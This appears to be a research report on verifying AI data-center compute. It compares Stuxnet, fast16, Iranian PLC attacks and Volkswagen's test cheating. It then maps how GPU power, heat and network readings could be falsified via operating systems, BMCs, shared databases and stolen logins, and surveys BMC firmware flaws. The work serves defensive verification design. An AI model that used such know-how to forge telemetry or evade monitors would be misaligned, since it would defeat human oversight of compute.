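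American officials made the largest claim, a delay of 18 months to two years. Sanger told WGBH (2012) that this was their internal estimate and that some outside experts he spoke to disagreed. His sources also seem to have dated the damage differently. An account of his reporting in International Business Times puts the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after the malware became public in 2010. IAEA figures, however, show the number receiving gas falling only from 3,936 in late May to 3,772 in late August. Officials who took part in an attack have reason to think well of it, and Iran had as much reason to play it down. A delay is also hard to measure because it depends on what Iran would have built otherwise. The growing stockpile rules out a long halt in production, but Iran might have produced more without the attack.

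### Why nobody compared the evidence

The IAEA had the best independent record of the failures but little access to anything that could explain them. Albright and colleagues report that Iran never let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify its type, and never declared which frequency converters it used. Inspectors therefore could not have compared the broken machines with the speeds in the controllers' memory.

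The plant's staff could have made this comparison, since they had the broken machines, the control records and free access to the hall. Sanger says in an interview published by the Belfer Center that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. The Iran Times reports that officials told him Iran had blamed its own designs and fired people. Both accounts come from the attackers' side, but they are consistent with a plant where machines had always broken and the readings gave staff no reason to suspect anything else.

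Comparing the speed on the screen with the number of broken rotors might not have helped the staff much, because a batch of badly made rotors would also have broken unusually often at a steady speed. The dates of the failures would have been more revealing if the staff had noticed that machines tended to break in whole groups about 27 days apart. Even then, they would have needed a second measurement of the speed, such as a sound recording in the hall, to learn that the screen was wrong.

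Staff at Natanz could also have examined the data passing between the monitoring computers and the controllers. Langner found that an infected WinCC computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data that the plant's own program did not use. He thinks anyone who had studied this traffic closely would have known within hours that something was wrong, as his team did in its laboratory in 2010.

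## Where else has one system misled several checks at once?

In 2005, while Stuxnet was still in preparation, somebody finished malware that falsified the results of calculations instead of sensor readings. SentinelLABS, the research team at the security company SentinelOne, published the first public account of it, *fast16*, in April 2026. The malware's two main files carry build dates of July and August 2005. Programmers can forge such dates, but the malware's targets include software from the same period.

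fast16 looked for programs that engineers use to simulate physical events such as car crashes and explosions. One part copied itself from machine to machine across a local network, relying on weak administrator passwords. The other was a driver, a program that runs inside Windows itself, and it sat between the disk and everything that read from the disk. When somebody started a program, the driver compared the program's code with 101 patterns and rewrote certain passages on their way into memory. The file on the disk stayed as it was. An engineer who suspected a damaged program and reinstalled it would have gained nothing, because the driver would have altered the new copy too.

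Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, identifies two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. According to Symantec, the malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and it lowered the calculated pressures only when the material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19. Symantec says it can pass 30 only inside an implosion bomb, where explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction starts.

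The reduction grew with density. One routine for LS-DYNA lowered the reported pressure linearly, from 100% of the true value at a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter to 1% at 60. At 33, the density in one of Symantec's tests, the program would have reported about 90% of the true pressure. The physicist David Albright says in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Zetter's report for Zero Day, that engineers would probably not have been suspicious of a reduction of 1% to 5%. With this routine, the loss exceeds 5% above a density of about 31.5.

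### Why a second computer gave the same wrong answer

Engineers repeat important calculations on a second machine because two machines seldom go wrong by accident in the same way. Plants install duplicate equipment for the same reason. But when the fast16 malware was on both machines, both ran the same altered code on the same input and produced the same wrong pressure. The match gave engineers a reason to trust the number and look for the fault in their design. SentinelOne points out that checking the result on a separate, clean system would have defeated the sabotage, and thinks the attackers made the malware spread to make such a check less likely.

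At Natanz, the readings passed through one controller. A facility infected with fast16 had a control point on every computer, but each held the same code, so machines that shared no hardware could still fail together.

However, they would have agreed only if they ran the same version of the software. Symantec divides the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and the malware lowered the pressure at different rates in different versions. By the same straight-line arithmetic, the four rates Symantec lists for AUTODYN would have left between 73% and 94% of the true pressure at a density of 33. The real differences would not match these figures exactly, because a false pressure changes the later steps of a simulation. But an engineer who ran one design on two versions might have got two different wrong answers, which would have been a warning.

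Some engineers may have noticed that their results looked wrong. Symantec found signs that the attackers added support for an older version of the software after covering a newer one, perhaps because users had gone back to the older version. This is a guess from the order of the rules, and people change software versions for other reasons. Zero Day quotes Symantec's Vikram Thakur as saying that in 2005 people still mostly trusted their computers.

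As far as anyone knows, no faulty result ever exposed fast16. Somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal in 2016 or October 2017 (sources differ), and almost none of the site's scanners flagged it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it in 2019 while looking for early malware built around the scripting language Lua. A line of text inside the file led him to the driver's name, fast16. The same name appeared in US National Security Agency (NSA) files that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2017. According to Zero Day, Guerrero-Saade and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, tried for years to work out what the code did and succeeded with the help of AI.

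### What the code shows and what people infer

Researchers can see the tampering in the code and largely agree on how it works. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis of one injected function, found that the function left results unchanged up to a threshold, then altered them linearly, and finally held them at a fixed fraction.

The targeted programs were harder to identify. SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for the patterns, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. Its strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, PKPM (a Chinese structural engineering package) and MOHID (a water-modeling program). Symantec later confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, though some of the patterns may belong to other programs.

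It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. Zero Day reports that the false pressures would have made them think the core had not been squeezed hard enough, so they would have wasted time fixing a design that worked. But in Symantec's test, the tampered simulation showed the material more compressed than it should have been. Both could happen in the same run, because a simulated material that pushes back less is easier to squeeze. Their conclusion would then depend on which output they trusted. Symantec leaves open whether they saw a false failure, a false success or inconsistent numbers.

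The case that Iran was the target is circumstantial. Albright bases it on the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, and he does not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. In 2007 US intelligence concluded that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. Albright thinks that a smaller program continued using only computer simulations. If he is right, the engineers had no explosive tests to check their results against, which made the simulations an especially good target.

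The evidence on who made fast16 is a single entry in the leaked NSA files. One file listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on other people's computers, so that they could avoid interfering with friendly operations. Its entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA knew of the malware and did not want its staff to disturb it, which would fit its own tool or an ally's. Zero Day also takes the entry as a sign that somebody had used fast16 against a real target, though no victim has come forward.

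The Chinese security company Antiy reads the episode differently in *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published within days of the SentinelOne report. Antiy treats US authorship as a fact and classes fast16 as a military operation rather than espionage. It praises SentinelOne's technical work but argues that SentinelOne published it during a tense period in the Middle East to intimidate Iran.

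Antiy also disputes SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet. The five years run to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, but Stuxnet was planted at Natanz in 2007, and its developers were already preparing it in 2005. Antiy is right about this, and Zero Day also calls the two programs contemporaries. Antiy's argument about motive is weaker, because it relies on the timing and on SentinelOne's government contracts. Antiy also has its own quarrel with SentinelOne, since one of the company's researchers had publicly criticized Antiy's terminology.

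Antiy's account of the damage has not held up well either. Antiy said the changes were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, too small to notice in one calculation, and warned that they could cause bridges and dams to fail years later. Symantec then found reductions of 10% or more in simulations of nuclear weapons. Albright doubts that the false results ever led to a faulty device, because engineers would have seen the simulations fail first.

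### Controllers open to the internet

A more recent set of attacks needed far less skill. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from seven US agencies, describes intrusions at water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026, which the agencies attribute to a group affiliated with Iran. They published the advisory in April as AA26-097A and updated it on July 22.

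The attackers looked for PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet. They connected from rented servers using the manufacturers' programming software, which plant engineers also use, and copied the project files, which contain a controller's program and settings. They then changed or deleted parts of the program and altered the data on control-room displays. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to staff.

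The controller ran the equipment, enforced the safety limits and raised the alarms, so one altered program could defeat all three functions. The agencies do not say whether the false display data came from the controllers or from separate changes to the display software.

At one site, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the logic for downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Like Stuxnet, it left the plant's normal functions in place while removing its protection. The two attacks otherwise had little in common. The Stuxnet attackers had to get malware into an isolated plant, tailor it to particular cascades and record convincing sensor values. The 2026 attackers used connections that the owners had left open, and the advisory says it does not highlight any new vulnerability in the products.

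Disabling an alarm is also much easier than deceiving it for two hours, as Stuxnet had to. A deleted alarm stays silent whatever the sensors measure, so the attacker needs no recording and doesn't have to know what normal pressures look like. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the altered displays were as consistent as Stuxnet's, so staff might have noticed a contradiction between two screens, or between a screen and the equipment.

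The simpler attack also left more evidence. Stuxnet returned a clean copy of the program when an engineer asked to see it. The agencies tell owners to compare the program running on the controller with a known good version, which can work if the attackers have not hidden their changes. They also warn that a backup may contain the malicious logic, in which case the two would match, and they recommend keeping backups offline.

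The agencies learned of the attacks through their work with the victims, some of which had suffered disruption and financial losses. They do not say what the victims' staff noticed first. They found the altered logic by examining project files. They also list internet addresses that owners can look for in their connection logs.

One of their recommendations does not depend on software. Some controllers have a physical switch that, when set to "run", blocks remote changes to the program. A remote intruder cannot turn it. Owners should check the program before setting the switch, because it also keeps in place whatever the attackers have already loaded.

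### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen case, the carmaker itself was the deceiver, as the data center operator would be in AI verification. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software to cheat on emissions tests in about 482,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

In the official emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyze the exhaust. Volkswagen's engine computer used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effectiveness on the road, where the cars gave off 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs.

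The testers' own instruments correctly measured a clean exhaust. Repeating the test on another day or in a better-equipped laboratory would have produced another pass, because every laboratory followed the same published schedule. The engine computer changed the exhaust before any instrument measured it, and the readings never passed through the computer, which makes this a shaped signal.

The cars also had a diagnostic system meant to warn of faults in the emission controls, but it did not report the higher emissions on the road. California's regulators later investigated why. Volkswagen had supplied the software that determined the results of both the laboratory test and the car's own diagnostics, so the two checks were less independent than they looked.

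Researchers who were not looking for fraud made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in ordinary driving. The team sampled the exhaust with portable analyzers carried in the cars on highways, in cities and in the hills. The team reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads and the portable equipment could not easily explain the results. Both Volkswagens had passed on the rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

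The team needed the separate equipment to measure the exhaust outside a laboratory. But a second set of independent instruments beside the laboratory rollers would have found nothing wrong. The researchers caught the difference because they measured under conditions that the software did not treat as a test. Similarly, a data center operator who knew when the verifier would be measuring could pause undeclared work, and the verifier's instruments would correctly detect none.

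The measurements alone did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the cars. California's regulators tested recalled cars in 2015 and found their road emissions were still too high. They and the EPA then made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September, more than a year after the original road tests, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software.

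The table sets these cases beside Stuxnet.

| Case | Deceiver | False or misleading information | Checks that failed together | Shared control point | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, from 2007 | Outside attackers | Replayed gas pressures and outdated rotor speeds | Screens, alarms and automatic protection | Plant controllers | Crashing computers in 2010, then analysis of the malware |
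| fast16, built in 2005 | Outside attackers, probably a state | Calculated pressures in simulations of explosives | Repeated calculations on several computers | Copies of one driver on all the computers | A search through old malware samples and a leaked NSA list |
| US controllers, 2026 | Outside attackers | Display data, with alarms disabled | Screens, alarms and automatic shutdowns | Controllers connected to the internet | Work with the victims and inspection of altered project files |
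| Volkswagen, model years 2009 to 2015 | The manufacturer | A genuinely clean exhaust, but only during tests | Repeated laboratory tests and the car's own diagnostics | Engine computer | Measurements on the road with portable equipment |

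## How do power, heat and network readings travel from an AI server to the person who reads them?

In a modern AI data center, several computers can report the same electricity use, and the route a reading takes determines who could have changed it. One example is the GB200 NVL72, a rack that the chipmaker NVIDIA sells as one large machine. The rack shown in the manual for NVIDIA's Mission Control management software (NVIDIA, 2025) has 72 AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), in 18 servers, nine switches that connect the GPUs to each other, and eight power shelves that supply the electricity.

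### Through the server's operating system

A GPU reports its own power use and temperature. The most common way to read these figures is in-band, meaning through the server's operating system. A program requests them from the driver, the software through which the operating system uses the GPU. NVIDIA's interface for these requests is the NVIDIA Management Library, which a small program called nvidia-smi uses to get the figures and print them. Lenovo's *Management options*, part of the documentation for its version of the newer GB300 rack, lists nvidia-smi as the in-band way to monitor and manage the GPUs.

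Large sites collect the same data automatically. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*, for instance, describes how a program on a rented machine can collect GPU measurements from DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software. For each GPU in a GB200 rack, NVIDIA lists power use, temperature, how busy the chip is and how much data it exchanges over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs.

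If a program gets power, heat and network readings from the driver, all three travel by the same route. Anyone with full control of the operating system could falsify all of them by altering the output of the driver or the program.

On a rented machine, the customer usually controls the operating system and the cloud company controls the hardware under it. A verifier who suspected the customer of covert computing could therefore compare the customer's readings with the company's own. The comparison would be much less useful if the customer and the company were working together.

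### Through the baseboard management controller

Out-of-band readings bypass the operating system. They come from the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that works even when the main processor has crashed or is off. Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, traced its connections on a widely used Supermicro board. The BMC had its own firmware chip and network port. It also shared a set of wires with the voltage regulator, which supplies the processor with electricity at the right voltage.

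The regulator and the BMC communicate over these wires by PMBus, an open standard for power management. The BMC sends a device's address and a command, and the device replies. One command reads the voltage the regulator supplies, and another changes it. On this board the operating system could also reach the BMC through an internal connection, so the in-band and out-of-band paths were not fully separate, even apart from flaws in the BMC's own software.

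A person or program elsewhere on the network usually queries a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) through Redfish, a standard web interface, or IPMI, an older one. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a query about one GPU in its DGX B200 server returns the GPU's current power, total energy used, temperature and power limit. A separate query returns the power of the whole server. For the GB200, NVIDIA also lists Redfish measurements of the data sent and received on each NVLink port, so a BMC can report network traffic as well as power and heat.

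The same baseboard management controller (BMC) answers both Redfish and IPMI queries, so comparing the two does not provide an independent check on a reading. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* lists Redfish as the default connection to a BMC and IPMI as the alternative. NVIDIA's *Unsupported BMC Functionalities in NIC Mode* covers a network card with its own BMC, where the same sensors disappear from both interfaces when the card runs in a restricted mode.

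Comparing the BMC's reading with the driver's is more useful, because a different computer handles each one. An intruder who had altered only the operating system would probably leave a mismatch. But both readings may come from the same sensor on the GPU's board, and if it is badly calibrated, both will be wrong by the same amount.

Redfish also carries commands. For the DGX B300 server, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists user accounts, BMC settings and power capping alongside the power and temperature sensors. Someone with the right login could lower a B200 GPU's power limit from its default of 700 watts to as little as 200. The GPU would then draw less power and normally work more slowly, so the lower reading would be accurate even though someone had deliberately reduced the power draw.

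### Power shelves and coolant

A power shelf converts the building's supply, at about 240 volts in NVIDIA's example, into direct current at about 50 volts for the servers. In the design NVIDIA describes, a shelf holds six power supplies of up to 5.5 kilowatts (kW) each. The shelf has its own controller, which reports the power, current and voltage going into and out of each supply. In racks without such shelves, servers usually plug into power strips, many of which have their own meters and network connections.

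The power shelf's readings don't pass through any server's operating system or BMC, so they can be used to check both. But the shelf is still controlled from the same place as the servers. NVIDIA's management software logs in to the shelf's controller with administrator rights, and it is set up to cut the shelf's output when it detects a leak affecting the whole rack.

Leaks matter because liquid cools much of the equipment. A cooling distribution unit pumps coolant to the racks and carries the heat away to the rest of the building's cooling system. Sensors measure how fast the coolant flows and how warm it is on the way in and out, and these figures give the heat removed. In one of the manual's examples, 70.9 liters a minute enter a rack at 26.03 °C and leave at 30.78 °C. If the coolant is water, that is about 1.18 kilograms a second warmed by 4.75 degrees, and water takes about 4,186 joules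 per kilogram for each degree:

1.18 × 4,186 × 4.75 ≈ 23,500 watts, or 23.5 kW.

A coolant with additives would carry somewhat less heat at the same flow, and the calculation leaves out any heat that escapes into the air.

### Through the building's systems

A site's building-management system runs its cooling, electrical and safety equipment. It usually collects readings from meters and cooling units using industrial protocols such as Modbus, which returns numbers from numbered locations in a device's memory, or BACnet, which gives each item a name and a type. Both protocols can also carry commands.

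NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* explains how the building's readings reach the software that manages the servers. The building-management system sends messages to a broker, a server that passes each message to every program that has asked for it. A value message contains only a number, a time and a flag for good or bad quality. A separate metadata message gives the number's unit and the equipment it belongs to. In NVIDIA's example, the value 32.5 without its metadata could be a coolant temperature or the percentage by which a valve is open.

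If the metadata assigned a busy rack's power to an idle one, or left out some of the racks that a meter supplies, a given rack's total would be wrong even though every number matched its meter. The false calibration that Langner suspects at Natanz would have worked similarly. An inspector therefore needs to check the labels against the cables as well as test the meter.

The timing rules also leave some room for stale data. The building-management system sends a value when it changes, and otherwise repeats it every 100 seconds. It also sends a timestamp, called a "heartbeat", every 10 seconds so that other programs can tell a steady reading from a lost connection. The heartbeat shows that the building-management system is running, but not that the meter behind a particular number is still responding. The quality flag is supposed to cover that case, but the building-management system sets the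 flag too.

NVIDIA intends the broker to strictly limit who can write what. The building's system may publish building readings and all metadata, while each server-side program may publish only under its own name. These rules would stop a hijacked server program from overwriting a meter's reading at the broker, but they are only as reliable as the broker's administrator. NVIDIA's companion guide describes a broker that comes with NVIDIA's software, while its Mission Control instructions require the customer to provide the broker as part of the building-management system.

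### Network counters

Counters at both ends of a connection measure network traffic. For NVLink traffic in a GB200 rack, the driver and the BMC can report the readings from the server's end. The switch at the other end has its own operating system and BMC, according to Lenovo. A set of NVIDIA programs called NMX collects the switches' readings, which were about 31 seconds old in the manual's example.

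Data travels between racks through network cards and ordinary switches, which also count the traffic they send and receive. Some network cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, contain a small computer. NVIDIA's *BMC Sensor Data* lists what the BlueField card's management controller reports, including the card's temperature and whether each network port has a working connection.

A network link with a counter at each end allows the two counts to be compared, which a single power meter does not. If a server's network card records much less data leaving than the switch records arriving, one of the counters is wrong. An intruder would have to alter both to avoid a mismatch. An operator could do this on its own equipment, but would also have to keep the counts consistent across every connection it altered.

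Counters only measure how much data moved, unlike the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose.

### Where the paths merge

The table shows which system could change each reading on its normal route to a central screen. "Operating system" and "BMC" refer to the server's, and the entries assume nobody uses one system to break into another.

| Reading | Operating system | BMC | Building-management system | Central database | Other systems on the path |
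|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power, temperature and NVLink traffic, through the driver | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
| GPU power, temperature and NVLink traffic, through the BMC | No | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Traffic counted by a switch | No | No | No | Yes | Switch software |
| Rack power at the power shelves | No | No | No | Yes | Shelf controller |
| Circuit power at the building's meters | No | No | Yes | Yes | Meter, broker |
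| Coolant flow and temperature | No | No | Yes | Yes | Cooling unit, broker |
| **Channels that one system can rewrite** | Power, heat, network | Power, heat, network | Power, heat | Power, heat, network | Broker: power, heat |

An operating system or BMC can rewrite all three channels, but only for its own server, so falsifying the example rack's readings this way would mean compromising 18 of them. The NVIDIA software that collects the readings makes this easier because it can also manage firmware across the rack. The building-management system covers the whole site but does not handle the counters for traffic between servers.

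Nearly all the readings end up in one central database. NVIDIA's *Observability Software* describes a cluster manager, the program that administers all the servers, sending its measurements to dashboards on one head node. Staff log in to the dashboards through an administrative account whose default password NVIDIA prints in the instructions. In a 2025 release, NVIDIA added ten dashboards, including one each for GPUs, rack power, the building and the network. Someone who could edit the shared database could make these four show matching false readings, even though they look like separate sources.

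Buying another company's monitoring product may not help either. Dynatrace's *NVIDIA BCM extension* takes its data from the same cluster manager, so it adds a screen and perhaps better alarms, but no new path for the readings.

An engineer could query a BMC or a power shelf directly to find changes made only in the database, but not changes made in the BMC itself.

Some channels share no machine before the database but could still fail together, because one system may hold the logins for several of them. A power shelf and a server's BMC are separate computers, but one cluster manager holds separate logins for the shelf, the NVLink software and the building's broker. A power-management program described in NVIDIA's Redfish documentation takes the BMC logins from a Kubernetes secret, a password store used by software that runs across many servers. An intruder who stole these logins could gain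 access to several channels without exploiting any flaw in the devices.

The building and server systems also both depend on rack names. Before a site opens, the two teams have to agree on an identifier for each rack so that their readings can be matched. NVIDIA warns that a mismatch would stop the software from associating a building reading with the right rack. One wrong list could therefore mislead both teams even if every device worked.

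NVIDIA recommends a firewall and encryption around the broker, partly to separate traffic from the building's equipment from the servers' traffic. This would slow down an intruder who got in through a server. It does little against the operator, who employs the teams running both systems and can give one person access to everything. Combining the readings is also convenient. According to NVIDIA's *Installation Notes* for ClusterMinder, another monitoring program, one collector can read server BMCs, switches, cooling units, power meters and backup power supplies.

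### How accurate the built-in readings are

A verifier who compares several readings needs to know how much they differ at an honest site. NVIDIA's example rack offers some evidence. All the GPUs whose readings appear in the listing were idle and of the same type, but their power ranged from 150.8 to 175.4 watts, a gap of about 16%. In each of the 18 servers, GPUs 0 and 3 had higher readings than GPUs 1 and 2. Random error would not produce such a regular pattern. Power use may really differ between the positions, or the board may measure it differently at each one.

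The screen also shows more precision than the sensors have. It gives values to as many as three decimal places, but most fall into groups about 4 watts apart, near 151, 155, 158.5 watts and so on, and the exact values 154.726 and 170.537 each appear three times. The sensor readings therefore probably move in steps of roughly 4 watts, although this is an inference from a single listing. Such a step is about 2.5% of an idle GPU's reading but only 0.4% of 1,000 watts, the highest limit NVIDIA gives for a B200 GPU.

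The larger totals agree better. The eight power shelves took in about 28.8 kW and delivered about 27.5 kW, so they lost roughly 5% in conversion. A different command in the manual gives 28.5 kW for the same rack, about 1% below the shelves' total, though the two readings may have been taken at different times. Readings from the GPUs and main processors totaled only 13.2 kW. Adding up the chips' readings would therefore miss more than half of this idle rack's consumption, because switches, network cards and other parts also use power. The chips' share would be higher under a heavy load.

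Different machines also report different quantities under similar names. NVIDIA lists each GPU's average power on its older H100 servers, but its instantaneous power on the B200. The two figures can differ widely while a GPU's load is changing, even when both are correct. For comparisons over hours or days, the running total of energy is often better, because occasional instantaneous readings can miss short bursts of work.

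Displays can also contain mistakes when nobody is cheating. The example lists all nine switches at 0 watts and 0 °C, although eight of them show utilization of 27% to 30%. Presumably the software was not receiving the values and printed zeros. The same listing mistakenly gives the GPUs' total utilization in watts. A verifier who treated every inconsistency as cheating would accuse many honest operators, and an operator with something to hide could blame a suspicious zero on the software.

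These comparisons show how well the readings agree, but not how accurate they are. Measuring the error of a GPU's sensor requires a calibrated meter on the supply to that GPU, with both instruments recording the same period under several loads.

### Monitoring a whole fleet through the customer's software

NVIDIA runs a service that sends readings from other companies' data centers to its own computers. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that it was generally available and free to owners of NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs.

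A small program on each server collects data about the server, its GPUs, NVLink and the network, and streams it to NVIDIA's cloud. Customers log in there to see power use, temperatures and errors across all their sites. The program only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so customers can check what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence is meant for customers who want accurate data about their own machines and so have little reason to falsify it. As evidence for an outside verifier, it has the weaknesses of any in-band reading, because the data passes through an operating system that the customer controls before it reaches NVIDIA's database. NVIDIA calls the data "customer managed and customizable". A customer could also install the program on only some servers. Publishing the source code lets people inspect the official version, but it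 doesn't prove that a given server is running it.

Location data has a similar problem. TechSpot reports that the service shows where GPUs are. According to NVIDIA, the customer enrolls servers in groups that belong to the same site, so the location may be only what the customer entered. NVIDIA also says that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware.

The service's check of GPU configuration is harder to fake than its other parts. NVIDIA says the program can request evidence of a GPU's configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the chip. A remote NVIDIA service compares the evidence with the values expected for that model and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and works only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An altered operating system could block the evidence but should not be able to forge the signature.

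The signed evidence covers the GPU's identity and configuration. NVIDIA does not describe signing the power, temperature or network readings, so a genuine GPU with approved firmware could pass the check while the software around it reported false values. Signing each power reading on the chip would partly fix this. The signature would protect the reading from tampering by the operating system or any later system, but it could not correct a faulty sensor or reveal work on a server that the customer had never enrolled.

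## Can a server's management controller be made to report false readings?

Anyone who controls the software on a baseboard management controller (BMC) could almost certainly change the readings it reports. Attackers and researchers have repeatedly taken over BMCs, but the published work is mostly about controlling the server, and faking the BMC's readings would be a further step.

Because a BMC keeps running while the server is off, an administrator can use it to start the machine from elsewhere on the network. The BMC on the Supermicro board that Chen and Oswald studied ran a version of Linux and offered a web page and two other services for remote management. *Lights Out*, a conference talk by Moore (2026), lists what one login to a BMC provides: the server's screen and keyboard, its power switch, the disk it starts from, and updates to its firmware (the software built into its chips).

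The BMC also reads the server's sensors and usually sets its fan speeds. Chen and Oswald found 12 devices on their board's shared wires, including the voltage regulator, which reports its own voltage and temperature. A program on the BMC converts the raw numbers into volts and degrees and sends them to anyone who queries the BMC. Someone who can change that program can change every reading sent this way. Stuxnet's code on the S7-417 controller was in the same position, between the sensor wires and the programs that relied on their signals.

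### Ways past the login

The oldest known weakness is in IPMI, the older of the two interfaces for querying a BMC. Version 2.0 of the standard requires a BMC to send a value derived from the account's password before login is complete, so an attacker can recover a weak password. Researchers described this in 2013, and manufacturers cannot patch it because it is part of the standard.

In May 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that answered IPMI queries from the public internet. According to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026), about two thirds of them disclosed a password hash before login, and Lava could have recovered the password from more than 30% of those hashes. Some of the BMCs belonged to companies that rent out AI chips and still used the factory passwords. Help Net Security's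 *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes two servers at one such company in the United States, which fixed the problem after Lava reported it.

Other flaws let an attacker in without a password. The best documented is CVE-2024-54085 (its entry in a public catalog of software flaws), which affects MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to server makers. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, made it public in March 2025. An attacker could use it to take control of the server, alter its firmware or permanently disable parts of the board. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10. AMI released patches on 11 March, and Greenbone, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, notes that HPE and Lenovo followed with updates for their own servers.

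On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. NIST gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to deal with it. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, no BMC flaw had been on the list before. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* compares the flaw to another login bypass that Eclypsium found in the same AMI product in 2023.

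Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented a much larger set of flaws in August 2026. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports 123 confirmed flaws in products from eight vendors, most of them unpatched at the time. Before this work, an intruder could enter about 12% of the BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password, and afterwards about a third. The sample came from runZero's customers, so it may not represent AI data centers.

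One of the flaws lets an attacker log in as any user on OpenBMC, open-source software that runs on Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField network cards and equipment at Google and Intel. runZero published its OpenBMC findings on 15 September in a post by todb (2026), also titled *Lights Out*. A server's BMC and the controller on its network card may come from different manufacturers and look like separate sources of readings, but if both run OpenBMC, one flaw could give an attacker access to both. The malware fast16 relied on something similar, because its copies on separate computers gave the same wrong answers.

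### Firmware that the controller should have refused

An intruder who gets past the login may lose access at the next restart or password change, but altered firmware stays in place even if the owner reinstalls the server's operating system. To guard against this, manufacturers digitally sign each firmware file with a secret key. Before installing a file, the BMC uses the matching public key to check that nobody has changed it.

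Supermicro needed three attempts to correct the check that should reject altered firmware on some of its boards. In January 2025 it fixed a flaw that let altered firmware pass. In September, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), from the security company Binarly, showed that this fix could be bypassed and described a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro fixed both problems, but Binarly bypassed those fixes too. The last patches came out in January 2026.

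The BMC had relied on a table inside the update file to determine which parts of the file the signature covered. Whoever altered the file could also alter the table, so that the check examined genuine code while the BMC installed something else. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that his modified code ran on the X13SEM-F board whether or not the owner had switched on the "root of trust", a hardware feature meant to protect the startup process.

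Ivanov concluded that the final patches work, with two reservations. Supermicro had kept the same signing keys, though other checks now prevent the older, flawed versions from being reinstalled. On the X13SEM-F the new check also runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of that system might be able to skip it.

There is no public sign that anyone used these flaws in an attack. CISA knew of no exploitation as of September 2025, according to the catalog entries at GCVE (2025) and in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

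### Flaws that only an administrator can use

The Supermicro flaws are of limited use to an attacker without an administrator's login, which is normally needed to install firmware. The same is true of several flaws made public in 2026. In June, Supermicro announced one that let an administrator run arbitrary commands on the BMC and possibly compromise it permanently. The security company ZeroPath counts 23 affected boards. *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026*, from the server seller Thomas-Krenn, covers another. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-18849* concerns a flaw in how its BMCs update their firmware.

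Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) describes a flaw in Cisco's version of the BMC that attackers could exploit without logging in. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) concerns Ironic, software that cloud companies use to set up physical servers.

| When in 2026 | Product | What the flaw allowed | What the attacker needed first |
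|---|---|---|---|
| January | Supermicro boards | Installing altered firmware | Permission to update firmware |
| April | Cisco servers | Logging in as administrator | Nothing |
| June | 23 Supermicro boards | Running commands on the BMC | Administrator login |
| July | Supermicro boards | Running code on the BMC | A login |
| July | Ironic | Sending raw commands to a server's BMC | Permission to set up that server |
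| August and September | OpenBMC | Logging in as any user | Nothing |
| Month not given | IBM Power servers | Running code on the BMC | Administrator login |

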